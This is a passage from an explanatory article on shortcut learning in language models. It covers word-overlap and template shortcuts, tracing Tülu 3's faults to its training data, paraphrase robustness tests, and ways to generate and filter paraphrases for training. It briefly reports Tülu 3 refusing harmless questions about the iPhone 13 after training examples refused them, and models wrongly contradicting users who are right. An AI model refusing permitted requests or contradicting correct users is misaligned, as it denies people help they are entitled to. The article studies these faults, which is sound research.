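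The models also learned these exceptions late. BERT's average accuracy on new MNLI pairs stopped improving around the fifth epoch (a full pass through the training data), but its accuracy on the exceptions kept improving until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when average accuracy levels off would therefore miss the later gains on the exceptions.

The number of exceptions a model needs depends on how hard they are. A similar dataset of paired questions has 247 counterexamples to the rule that questions with the same words mean the same thing. Pretraining barely helped the models with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". When Tu and colleagues trained models on nearly 12,000 such pairs, accuracy rose slowly to about 90%, whereas every model soon reached 100% when trained on the same number of HANS pairs.

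Exceptions have the same effect in recent chatbot training. Murray and colleagues retrained models on different numbers of the questions that had led Tülu 3 to deny true claims about inventions. When they added questions in the same format about real inventors, with correct answers, the models became less likely to reject true claims and still rejected more than 90% of false ones.

### Larger models and longer training

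If exceptions are slow to learn, longer training should reduce reliance on a shortcut. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared models after one and six epochs of training on MNLI. The test used HANS sentence pairs with high word overlap. Predicting entailment from overlap alone is correct for half of these pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

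| Model | Epochs | Ordinary test | Overlap rule right | Overlap rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

RoBERTa-base improved by 67 points on the pairs that defeat the rule, while its ordinary test score rose by 1.2 points. The larger version had mostly avoided the rule after one epoch. BERT-base is less convincing. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the difference between the last two columns, which fell from 93.7 to 18.5 for BERT-base, but much of that fall came from doing worse on pairs where the rule works. Its average over both kinds of pair rose only from about 50% to 53%, so it had dropped the shortcut without learning a much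 better rule.

The gains also varied by task. On the hard question pairs, the best model got only 42% right where the overlap rule was wrong. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn better from rare kinds of text. In pretraining, these models predicted improbable sentences much better than smaller models did, but probable ones only slightly better. The study covered a single shortcut, and its models are small by today's standards. Fine-tuning for more epochs also differs from repeating documents in pretraining, which can cause overfitting.

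Evidence from 2026 gives less reason to expect scale to solve the problem. Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. In one learned correlation, the words "Write a Python function" made the model leave out its usual introductory sentence. All three sizes had clearly learned three such correlations, though the smallest model was the most consistently affected. In the 8-billion-parameter version, later training on preferences and rewards strengthened some correlations and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

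Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from sentence pairs and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy eight large language models kept. The seven that answered directly kept 36–70% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. OLMo 3 kept 68% on MNLI at 7 billion parameters and 70% at 32 billion. All eight models kept more on newly written pairs in MNLI's style than on new pairs without its usual cues, so memorised test questions do not explain the result. However, a model that guesses from "not" when the nouns are missing may still use the nouns when they are present. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that such scores are better evidence about the benchmark than about the model.

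The remaining model in their study, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning might therefore reduce the use of cues, but this is one model tested on 400 items per task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that when several models predicted grades from data with spurious features, their predictions got worse the longer they reasoned. A few worked examples in the prompt removed the problem.

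Studies of other kinds of shortcut also have mixed results. In *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the largest models tested were four times as resistant as the smallest to false claims in the prompt, but twice as prone to copying irrelevant words from it.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images with text. They scored each model on the group of images where it did worst. Larger models did better when the images contained one spurious feature (a rank correlation of 0.48), but size made no clear difference when there were two (0.05). The amount of training data still correlated with the score when there were two features (0.41). Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones did slightly worse on average in both tests. This suggests that some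 of the apparent benefit of size comes from the better data and designs that larger models tend to have.

### What the two-feature model leaves out

The most important thing the shop's model leaves out is pretraining. A pretrained model starts fine-tuning with features that already capture much of what a sentence means, which corresponds to a larger meaning feature in the shop's model. If that feature's size were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the first step would give it a weight of 0.40, and it would move the score by 0.32, more than the phrase's 0.30. The model would then classify every message correctly from the first step, even with the same skewed data.

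*Belief-Sim* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence that pretrained features can have this effect. It trained language models to predict which people would believe misinformation, then removed shortcut features from the input. The predictions hardly ever changed when training had updated only the output layer and left the pretrained features as they were. They changed somewhat more often when the whole model had been trained, with up to 11% of predictions changing for one model.

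But pretrained features also track wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' internal representations distinguish descriptions that share most of their words but differ in an object, an attribute or a relation. The representations often failed to do so, even in the upper layers, where one would expect meaning to matter most. Instruction tuning changed the lower half of the network very little.

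The shop's model also cannot memorise individual orders. A large network can fit the 160 exceptions one by one, perhaps by memorising their order numbers, which reduces its error on them without improving its use of meaning. A perfect training score is therefore weaker evidence of learning in a real network than in the shop's model at step 42.

Finally, the model calculates each step from all 800 messages, while real training uses small random batches. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that full-batch training favours shortcuts in the long run, while the randomness of small batches favours the real features. However, random batches do not always prevent shortcut learning, since LaBonte and Muthukumar's network trained on them and still learned only the shortcut when exceptions were very rare.

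## Failures traced to phrasing in language models

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model could label the sentence pairs in SNLI and MNLI from only one sentence of each pair. The correct label depends on both sentences, so a model that beats guessing must be using clues in the one it sees. Crowd workers had built both collections by reading a sentence and writing three more, one for each label. A simple word-based classifier, trained and tested on the workers' sentences alone, chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%.

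The clues came from the workers' habits, such as using "not" to write contradictions. For "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Other clues may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

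Models that saw both sentences also did best on pairs where the clues worked. The strongest of three scored 93.4% on the pairs that the one-sentence classifier got right and 72.7% on the others, though the others may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the clues. Gururangan and colleagues warn against simply deleting the easy pairs. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a clue to the other two categories.

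*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set that exposes reliance on word overlap. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a rule based on word overlap predicts that it does, because the first sentence contains every word of the second. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, mostly scored below 10% on pairs where this rule fails. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

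Guessing would have scored 50%, so models that got nearly everything wrong must have been consistently following a wrong rule. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, with 76% correct, but they did about equally well whether the overlap rule gave the right or wrong answer.

McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the models' design. They counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it (Tu and colleagues counted 727 that contradict it). About half of the 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could classify those correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

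Adding 30,000 pairs built on HANS's own sentence patterns brought most of the models to high scores on HANS. But in one version of the experiment, every passive example the researchers added had a second sentence that did not follow from the first. BERT then scored 0% on passives where it did follow, so it had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive means "does not follow".

### Sentence patterns tied to a kind of fact

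In their OLMo-2 experiment, Shaib and colleagues planted the correlation themselves, so they knew what shortcut was available. They took pairs of names, such as Paris and France, from a database derived from Wikipedia. The pairs covered 17 relations, including country, genre and occupation, each with its own template. They fine-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples.

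The paper uses the question "Where is Paris located?" as an illustration, but its training sentences are vaguer. A country fact reads "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". A genre fact links a work to its genre with the phrase "evidently shares an established relationship with". The model has to supply the second name. The researchers kept the wording neutral so that no word would hint at the relation, which leaves the template as the main clue to it.

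They tested five kinds of prompt: the training wording, three variants that keep its template but swap in synonyms, antonyms or random words, and a paraphrase that breaks the template. Each kind came in two versions, one based on the fact's own template and one on the template of an unrelated kind of fact. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the score for the fact's own template first.

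| Prompt | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Opposites | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

When tested in the training wording, the models scored 0.92–0.94 with a fact's own template and 0.40–0.51 with another fact's template. The largest model's score dropped the most between the two. Versions without instruction tuning gave similar results.

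Replacing the training wording with a paraphrase lowered the score less in larger models, by 0.40 for the smallest model, 0.17 for the middle one and 0.10 for the largest. But when the paraphrase came from a different relation's template, the largest model lost another 0.34 and the smallest only another 0.09. A paraphrase breaks the part-of-speech pattern, so the large model must have associated the relation with something else in the wording, possibly individual words, since the paraphrase of the country sentence keeps "fundamental association". Some of the large model's advantage on paraphrases may therefore come from a shortcut that covers more wordings.

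Memorising which names go together would not by itself explain these failures. Paris and France certainly appeared in the models' pretraining data, but a model that relied only on the pair would answer "France" whatever the template, and its score would barely change. The wrong answers also tend to fit the borrowed template. Given Catalonia in the template for what kind of thing something is, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "province" instead of "Spain". Given the United Kingdom in the country template, it answered "England" instead of "London".

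Memorised pairs probably still explain part of the result, because 40–51% of the answers stayed correct under the wrong template. But memorisation alone was not enough, since the models rarely produced the paired name when the sentence contained random words. Similarly, a model may recite a fact in its training wording but fail to retrieve it from a question. Most likely, the models had memorised the pairs, and the wording determined which one they recalled.

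This was less clearly a mistake. A sentence about Catalonia's "fundamental association" does not indicate that the answer should be Spain, and "province" is a reasonable reply. The template was the model's best evidence of which relation the sentence meant. The experiment shows that a model can learn to associate a sentence pattern with a kind of fact, but not that it would follow the pattern if the words stated the relation plainly.

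The result with opposites has a similar weakness. The country sentence becomes "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking a detachment from something roughly means being attached to it, so the two reversals nearly cancel out and "France" is still a sensible ending. A high score on this prompt is therefore not evidence that the model ignored its meaning.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in models trained on ordinary data, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection that puts existing datasets into fixed templates. They counted a template as familiar for an example if the model had already answered that example correctly with it. On one set of messages labelled by sentiment, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on synonym prompts with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. This method would produce a gap even without a shortcut,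 because a model that gets a question wrong is likely to get it wrong again when a few words are replaced with synonyms. The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that the model had trained on FlanV2.

### Tracing a fault to its training examples

Murray and colleagues used one tool to find faults in finished models and another to trace those faults back to the training examples that caused them.

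The search tool, SURF, starts with a written description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large pool of short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". A language model writes prompts that each fit up to five of the prompt descriptions, the model under test answers them, and a third model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and weights each prompt description by the total score of the kept prompts that used it. Descriptions with higher weights are more likely to be picked in the next round. For example, a description used in two kept prompts, with scores of 90 and 80, has a weight of 170, so SURF is about twice as likely to pick it as one used only in a prompt that scored 80. Each round tries about 360 prompts, and a run has up to 20 rounds.

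The researchers ran SURF on Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, which have all since been superseded. When they searched for wrongful contradiction, 52% of the final prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered it, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 85% for the open model Tülu 3. These are not error rates in ordinary use, because SURF selects the prompts that best trigger the fault.

Most of the faults did not depend on the exact wording of the prompt. When the researchers ran 20 variations of each leading prompt 100 times each, the faults typically recurred in tens of per cent of the runs, only slightly less often than with the original prompts. Haiku's errors with sums were more sensitive to wording. It wrongly answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers tried dozens of other versions and found no clear pattern.

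Tracing a fault requires the training data, so this part of the study used Tülu 3, whose developers have published all of it. Sometimes a keyword search is enough to find the source. In several training examples, the assistant refuses to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the finished model refused to answer harmless questions about the phone.

For less obvious cases, the researchers built TURF. A language model first writes ten descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a faulty response, TURF identifies the descriptions most responsible for the fault and finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data. It then counts the kinds of prompt those responses answered. The suspected trigger is the feature of the faulty prompt with the highest count. For Tülu 3's tendency to answer formally worded questions with code, the trigger was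 "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 out of 1,000.

A high count shows that a feature is frequent among such examples, but the feature could be just as common everywhere else, like the "Hello" in the shop's messages. TURF therefore identifies possible causes, which the researchers tested by changing either the prompts or the training data.

LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas, appears in 23% of the prompts in one of Tülu 3's maths collections and in 0.07% of those in its other maths data. In the first collection, 65% of the responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so its responses sometimes include made-up SymPy output. When the researchers added LaTeX to questions from another maths set without changing their content, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The association between LaTeX and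 SymPy had persisted through a later stage of training that rewarded correct maths answers.

Layout had a similar effect. Some of Tülu 3's training examples are tasks that involve extracting information from a text, with headings such as "Context:" and instructions to answer in one word. The researchers put 1,500 logic questions into this layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, changed very little, so the layout had not made the questions much harder. But Qwen2 differs from Tülu 3 in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that the extraction examples were the cause. Retraining Tülu 3 without them would be a better test.

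The researchers retrained models to study the false denials about inventions. The roughly 250 questions that contributed to these denials belong to a collection of about 11,000 prompts meant to make Tülu 3 less ready to agree with users. Removing the 250 questions made the retrained models less likely to deny true claims about inventions, as did adding questions about real inventors. Removing the whole collection lowered the general rate of denials further, so the other prompts had also contributed. This is stronger evidence than tests on a finished model, because the researchers changed only the training examples. However, they repeated only the first stage of fine-tuning, not the later reinforcement learning.

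A second retraining experiment examined a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase ends 93% of the answers to such problems in its training data. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the data, the retrained model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, the model used it at intermediate rates, so it had learned roughly how often the phrase occurred.

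Tülu 3 denied true inventions less often when other exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were denials. The training questions had stood alone, so the model may have learned the habit of denial for short, isolated questions. A test that puts long instructions before every question could therefore miss a fault that users encounter when they type a single line.

Removing the suspected examples does not always work. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried it on broader habits of OLMo models, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Retraining without the suspected examples made little difference to most of these habits. The invention questions are easy to find and remove because they share one narrow format. A habit like reassuring users could come from examples scattered throughout the data, which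 would make it much harder to filter out.

### Benchmark questions in other words

Few researchers can inspect a commercial model's training data, and fewer can retrain the model. An easier test is to reword a benchmark's questions and see whether the score falls. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) gave about 600 multiple-choice science questions to two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model reworded the questions for the other, and the answer options stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. The largest drop was Mistral's on the easier questions, from 84% to 74%.

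Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found a similar decline in a much larger study. They tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the models did worse on paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. The models' ranking hardly changed, so a benchmark with fixed wording may still be a fair way to compare them. On average, a model's answer changed across the six wordings for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

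A model can answer consistently across paraphrases and still be inaccurate. Several of the weakest models gave nearly the same answers whatever the wording but scored about 24%, roughly what guessing among four options would achieve. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that robustness to paraphrased questions usually improves with model size, although gaps remain.

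A model that learned shortcuts from its training data would lose points in these tests, but so would one that memorised the benchmark. Popular test questions are often copied online and end up in pretraining data. Memorising them is a kind of dependence on wording, but it mainly inflates the benchmark score, whereas a shortcut also causes errors on new questions. Lunardi and colleagues found slightly more models losing points on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, but with only six benchmarks the correlation (−0.33) was not statistically significant.

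Some of the measured drop may also come from flawed paraphrases. Navarro Carranza checked some by hand and found that the models had occasionally added or dropped information, a problem that also affects tests of robot policies on reworded instructions. Some errors seemed to come from the strict answer format. But when a paraphrase failed the automatic checks three times, Navarro Carranza used the original question instead, which would make the measured drop too small.

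A drop in the average score can also hide changes in both directions. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Qwen3-8B solved 48% of a set of school maths problems in their original wording. Most of these, 43.6% of the full set, it got wrong in at least one rewording. It also solved at least one rewording of problems it had originally got wrong, which made up another 40.8% of the set. These changes nearly balance, so comparing average scores could miss most of them.

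In the study, Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the same maths problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% in every wording. The effect of a typical rewording can be much smaller than this 55-point gap. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of spoiling a correct answer, only 36% of correct answers would remain correct across 20 rewordings. The study also reports that strong models lose more correct answers to rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. Much of this difference arises because a model that is right 93% of the time has few wrong answers left to correct.

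Across all the models, breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, while adding blank space did so for 11.7%. Adding blank space changes no words, so phrasing cannot explain all of the instability. The 48.9% may partly reflect bad rewrites. In the paper's example, which is abridged, the rewrite asks several questions about the thickness of books but gives none of the measurements, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. If the full rewrite also lacked the measurements, Phi-4 was right. A language model had approved the rewrites, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check its judgements against people's.

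Which answers change would be better evidence of a shortcut than the size of the drop. Suppose the shop's staff delete "could you please check" from their 200 test messages. A model that follows the phrase rule now labels every message a refund. Its answers change only on the 100 messages that contained the phrase, always from "delivery" to "refund". This makes 80 delivery messages wrong and 20 refund messages right, so the score falls from 80% to 50%. Memorised questions or careless paraphrases could also cause a 30-point drop, but they would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

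## How paraphrases are generated, checked and varied

Paraphrase augmentation gives each rewording the label of the original message, so for training purposes a paraphrase is a rewording that keeps whatever makes that label correct. This is not always the same as keeping the meaning.

### What counts as a paraphrase

*Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Instructions on Paraphrase Generation* (Vahtola, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a published list of 25 ways to paraphrase a sentence. In that list, "Chris is slim" and "Chris is skinny" count as paraphrases because they describe much the same build. But "slim" is usually a compliment and "skinny" often isn't, so a model that classifies opinions might need different labels for them.

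Whether a rewording counts as a paraphrase depends on the task. The list includes changes of tense, such as turning "My parcel is going to the wrong address" into "My parcel went to the wrong address". Both are delivery messages, so the shop can give them the same label. If the label also recorded whether staff could still redirect the parcel, the tense would affect the label and the rewording would not be a paraphrase.

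Dropping a hedge can also preserve the label in one task and change it in another. "I think I was charged twice" and "I was charged twice" are both refund requests. But in a collection of sentence pairs like SNLI, "The parcel may arrive today" does not imply "The parcel will arrive today", so the pair is labelled neutral. Changing "may" to "will" in the first sentence changes the label to entailment.

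A synonym can also change which object or action a command describes. The rewritten robot commands in *CoTinyVLA* include "dark bowl" for "black bowl" and "fetch" for "pick up". "Dark bowl" works if the black bowl is the only dark one on the table. If there is a navy bowl beside it, the command fits both, but the recorded movement is towards only one. "Fetch" may also mean bringing the bowl back, which "pick up" does not.

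In general, the more detailed the correct answer is, the more a paraphrase has to preserve. For example, a paraphrase of a customer's message can omit the order number if the model only sorts messages by topic, but not if the model has to look up the order.

Two other kinds of added text are easy to confuse with paraphrases. A counterfactual example keeps most of the wording and changes the answer. An auxiliary view presents the same knowledge in another form, which matters mainly when a model has to learn facts.

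| Kind of text | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Could you please check where my parcel is? | delivery |
| Paraphrase | Where has my parcel got to? | delivery |
| Counterfactual example | Could you please check where my refund is? | refund |
| Auxiliary view | Questions about missing parcels go to the delivery team. | none |

### Four ways to write them

The simplest method, synonym substitution, replaces single words with near-synonyms from a thesaurus. It might turn the original in the table into "Could you please confirm where my package is?", which leaves the template intact. Some programs also delete, insert or swap words at random. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can delete a "not" and make the label wrong. Another variant hides a word and has a language model such as BERT fill the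 gap. The most likely word is not always a synonym, so "My parcel is late" could become "My parcel is here".

Back-translation translates an English sentence into another language, such as Chinese, and then back into English. The second translation starts from the Chinese alone, so it often has different words from the original and sometimes a different structure. The developer has little control over what changes, and a polite opener may well remain because a good translation keeps politeness.

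A trained paraphraser learns from pairs of sentences with similar meanings. *D-PAGE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) treated paraphrasing as translation from English into English, and its training data included 4.8 million pairs of similar questions from a website. Such models usually produce several outputs through beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. Quality drops further down the list of outputs. On the website questions, the best of eight rewrites scored 0.350 for overlap with known paraphrases, and the eighth scored 0.271. Feeding random noise into the model mostly produced the same sentence each time.

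Xu and colleagues instead gave their model several "rewriting patterns", each a set of numbers that influences which words the model chooses. For each training pair, the program calculated the model's error under every pattern, then updated only the pattern with the smallest error and the parts of the model that all patterns share. The patterns therefore specialised in different kinds of rewriting. With eight patterns, the average overlap score on the questions was 0.317, compared with 0.294 for the eight beam search outputs. On a second dataset, the two methods were about equal.

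Wang and colleagues built their paraphraser, DoAug, from a small Llama language model with 1 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 100,000 pairs of sentences. They then took sentences that each had five paraphrases and converted all the texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Finally, they used a technique called direct preference optimisation on 50,000 examples to make the model more likely to write the paraphrase farthest from the original and less likely to write the nearest.

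The most convenient way to generate paraphrases today is to prompt a general language model. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024) used the instruction "Paraphrase this text or sentence 5 times". A developer can also ask for a particular kind of change. Vahtola and colleagues gave GPT-4 the definition of each of the 25 operations on their list and asked for 25 sentence pairs illustrating it. On average, four annotators judged that 85% of the pairs were paraphrases but only 70% followed the requested operation.

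GPT-4 did well with synonyms and changes between active and passive. It did worse when the change depended on the rest of the sentence. For example, it shortened "The cat chased the mouse and the dog chased the squirrel" to "The cat chased the mouse and the dog did, too", which means that the dog chased the mouse. GPT-4 wrote both halves of each pair, so these results do not show how well it would reword a message written by a customer, and newer models may do better. The annotators agreed only moderately about which pairs were paraphrases, so people who check paraphrases by hand can be expected to disagree on some of them.

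### Making several rewrites differ

Multi-sample rewriting needs several rewrites of each message, and they are of little use if they are nearly identical. The simplest method is to send the same request to the model several times. Each call is made without reference to the earlier outputs, so the model tends to repeat the same wording. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, can help, but Wang and colleagues found that it worked less well than their preference training.

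Asking for several rewrites in one call is usually better, because the model predicts each rewrite from text that includes the earlier ones and can avoid repeating them. Cegin and colleagues obtained their baseline of five paraphrases per message this way. They then compared three ways to get more variety in a second round, all borrowed from studies in which people wrote the paraphrases.

Chaining uses each rewrite as the starting point for the next. Cegin and colleagues chose the starting points by averaging the embeddings of all the first-round texts with the same label and picking the texts farthest from that average. The meaning can drift along a chain until the label no longer fits. If each rewrite had an independent 95% chance of keeping the label, about 77% would still have the right one after five rewrites in a row. The study chained only once, so it did not test long chains.

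To choose the banned words, which the model must avoid, the researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on the first-round texts and took the three words that best predicted each label, excluding names. In the shop's data, these might include "check", which is a habit of the customers, but they could equally include "parcel", which determines the topic, because the classifier does not distinguish between the two kinds of word. Banning "parcel" does no harm if the model writes "package" instead. However, the banned words are chosen for a whole label, so they may be irrelevant to the particular message being paraphrased.

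With hints, the prompt instead includes three of the most unusual first-round paraphrases of the same message as examples, and the model writes five more.

All of these methods change the prompt. Kowshik, Divekar and Malik (2024), in *CorrSynth*, changed the way the model picks each word. Their method generates several texts in parallel and makes a word less likely in one text if it is currently likely in another. For two texts x and x′ with prompts a and b, the probability of choosing a word as the next word of x is proportional to

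P(word | a, x so far)^γ / P(word | b, x′ so far)^(γ − δ)

The same rule applies to x′ with the roles exchanged. The exponent γ weights the text's own prompt, and γ − δ is the strength of the contrast with the other text.

Suppose γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, and the model has three candidates for the next word.

| Word | Probability in x | Probability in x′ | New probability in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
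| where | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| any | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The new value for "please" is 0.60/√0.60 = 0.77, or 0.41 after dividing by the total for all three words. "Where" overtakes "please" because the other text is unlikely to use "where". Dividing by a very small probability could also promote nonsense, so the method keeps only words that are at least a thousandth as likely as the top choice.

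Kowshik and colleagues used CorrSynth to write new labelled examples, such as news headlines and film reviews, rather than to paraphrase existing ones. With the small model Phi-3 Mini as the generator, contrasting texts that had the same label with each other reduced a measure of overlap between texts from 36.7 to 17.6, close to the 18.2 of text written by people. The average accuracy of classifiers trained on the generated text rose from 76.8% to 81.9%, but most of the gain came from one of the four datasets, where the task is to decide whether a question about a product is humorous. Accuracy rose by 16 points on that dataset and by one or two on the others.

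The formula could also apply to several rewrites of one message. The shop would then want to contrast rewrites that share a label, because contrasting deliveries with refunds would push the two topics towards different words and could create new links between wording and label. CorrSynth also needs the model's probabilities for every possible next word, so it does not work with commercial models that return only text.

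### From drafts to a checked set

A developer still has to discard bad rewrites and choose among the good ones. One way to combine the steps is the following.

1. Ask a language model for six rewrites of the message in one call, each in a different form, such as a question, a statement or a complaint.
2. Discard any rewrite that is empty, repeats the original or has lost a number or a name.
3. Ask a second model whether each remaining rewrite requests exactly the same thing as the original, and have a person check a sample of its decisions.
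4. Compute embeddings and discard any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original is below a threshold, say 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
5. Keep the original. For each remaining rewrite, find the distance to the nearest text already kept, and add the rewrite for which this distance is largest. Repeat until there are enough.
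6. If too few rewrites survive, ask for more. If that fails too, use the original alone.

The threshold is only an example, and a developer would have to set it by looking at rewrites on either side of it. The fifth step is called greedy selection because it makes the best choice at each stage without reconsidering earlier ones. Suppose three rewrites of "Could you please check where my parcel is?" remain, with these invented distances (1 minus the cosine similarity).

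| Rewrite | Distance from original | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|
| A: My parcel still isn't here, any news? | 0.25 | |
| B: My parcel still hasn't come, any news? | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| C: Where has my parcel got to? | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The procedure adds A first. B is then 0.04 from its nearest text, A, while C is 0.15 from its nearest text, the original, so the procedure adds C next. Ranking the rewrites only by distance from the original would have chosen A and B, which are almost the same sentence.

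An embedding threshold cannot replace the check by a second model. "My parcel has arrived" and "My parcel hasn't arrived" have opposite meanings but share nearly all their words, and their embeddings are likely to be close. The threshold mainly removes off-topic rewrites.

Greedy selection also makes mistakes in the earlier checks more harmful. A rewrite that has changed the request tends to be farther from the original than one that hasn't, so if it gets through the checks, the selection step will favour it. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the risk. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rewrites of each sentence, and the researchers kept the one with the most common words and the one with the rarest. The pair passed only if three annotators were all certain that both rewrites still meant the same as the original. Only 56% of the maths problems (738 of 1,319) and 52% of the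 sentences in a translation dataset passed.

Other studies report far fewer failures. Cegin and colleagues checked half of their paraphrases by hand and found none invalid, after removing malformed outputs. Wang and colleagues found that 95% of DoAug's paraphrases were valid. Both studies checked whether the meaning was similar and the label still right, for tasks such as sorting news by topic. Their low failure rates may not hold for other tasks. Changing a single word can change the answer to a maths problem, and choosing the two extremes out of 20 also makes errors more likely.

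### Stock openers

By default, a language model tends to begin many of its rewrites the same way. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, ran into this problem when they reworded requests to test email assistants. With a single rewrite per request, the generator used the same opener repeatedly, so the test would have measured the effect of one phrase instead of the effect of a style.

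A stock opener in the training data could become a new shortcut. Suppose the shop has one rewrite of each message, and the generator begins 280 of the delivery rewrites and 120 of the refund rewrites with "I was wondering". Of the opener's 400 occurrences, 70% are then in delivery messages, which gives a z of 8 in the test described earlier, well above the threshold of about 5. Even if the generator used the opener equally often for both topics, the rewrites would cover few wordings.

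To counter this, Chen and colleagues asked for six candidates in one call and assigned each a different framing from a menu written for the requested style. An indirect request, for example, could be framed as hinting at a need or as wondering whether the assistant happens to know something. The program also counted how often it had kept each opener. Among the candidates that passed its checks, it chose the one with the least-used opener, breaking ties at random so that no framing on the menu had an advantage.

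If the program has kept 40 sentences that begin with "I was wondering", 12 with "Any idea" and 11 with "Not sure", it next picks the candidate that begins with "Not sure". Over a long run, this evens out the openers, but the rest of each sentence could still follow a fixed pattern.

A shop that used the rule for training data should probably count openers separately for each topic. With a single count, every opener could be used 50 times while most of the "Any idea" messages were still about deliveries. With separate counts, each opener would become about equally common in both topics.

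In the study, a program confirmed that each rewrite kept every number and protected detail. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the rewrite asked for the same information, whether it had the intended style and, for most styles, whether a person might have typed it. Two of the researchers independently labelled 120 rewrites and agreed completely about whether the intent was the same. The checks were strict, and in one set of 90 workplace tasks, only 64 had an indirect version that passed. The excluded tasks may be the hardest to reword, and training data filtered this way would lack paraphrases of them too.

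### A reward for being different

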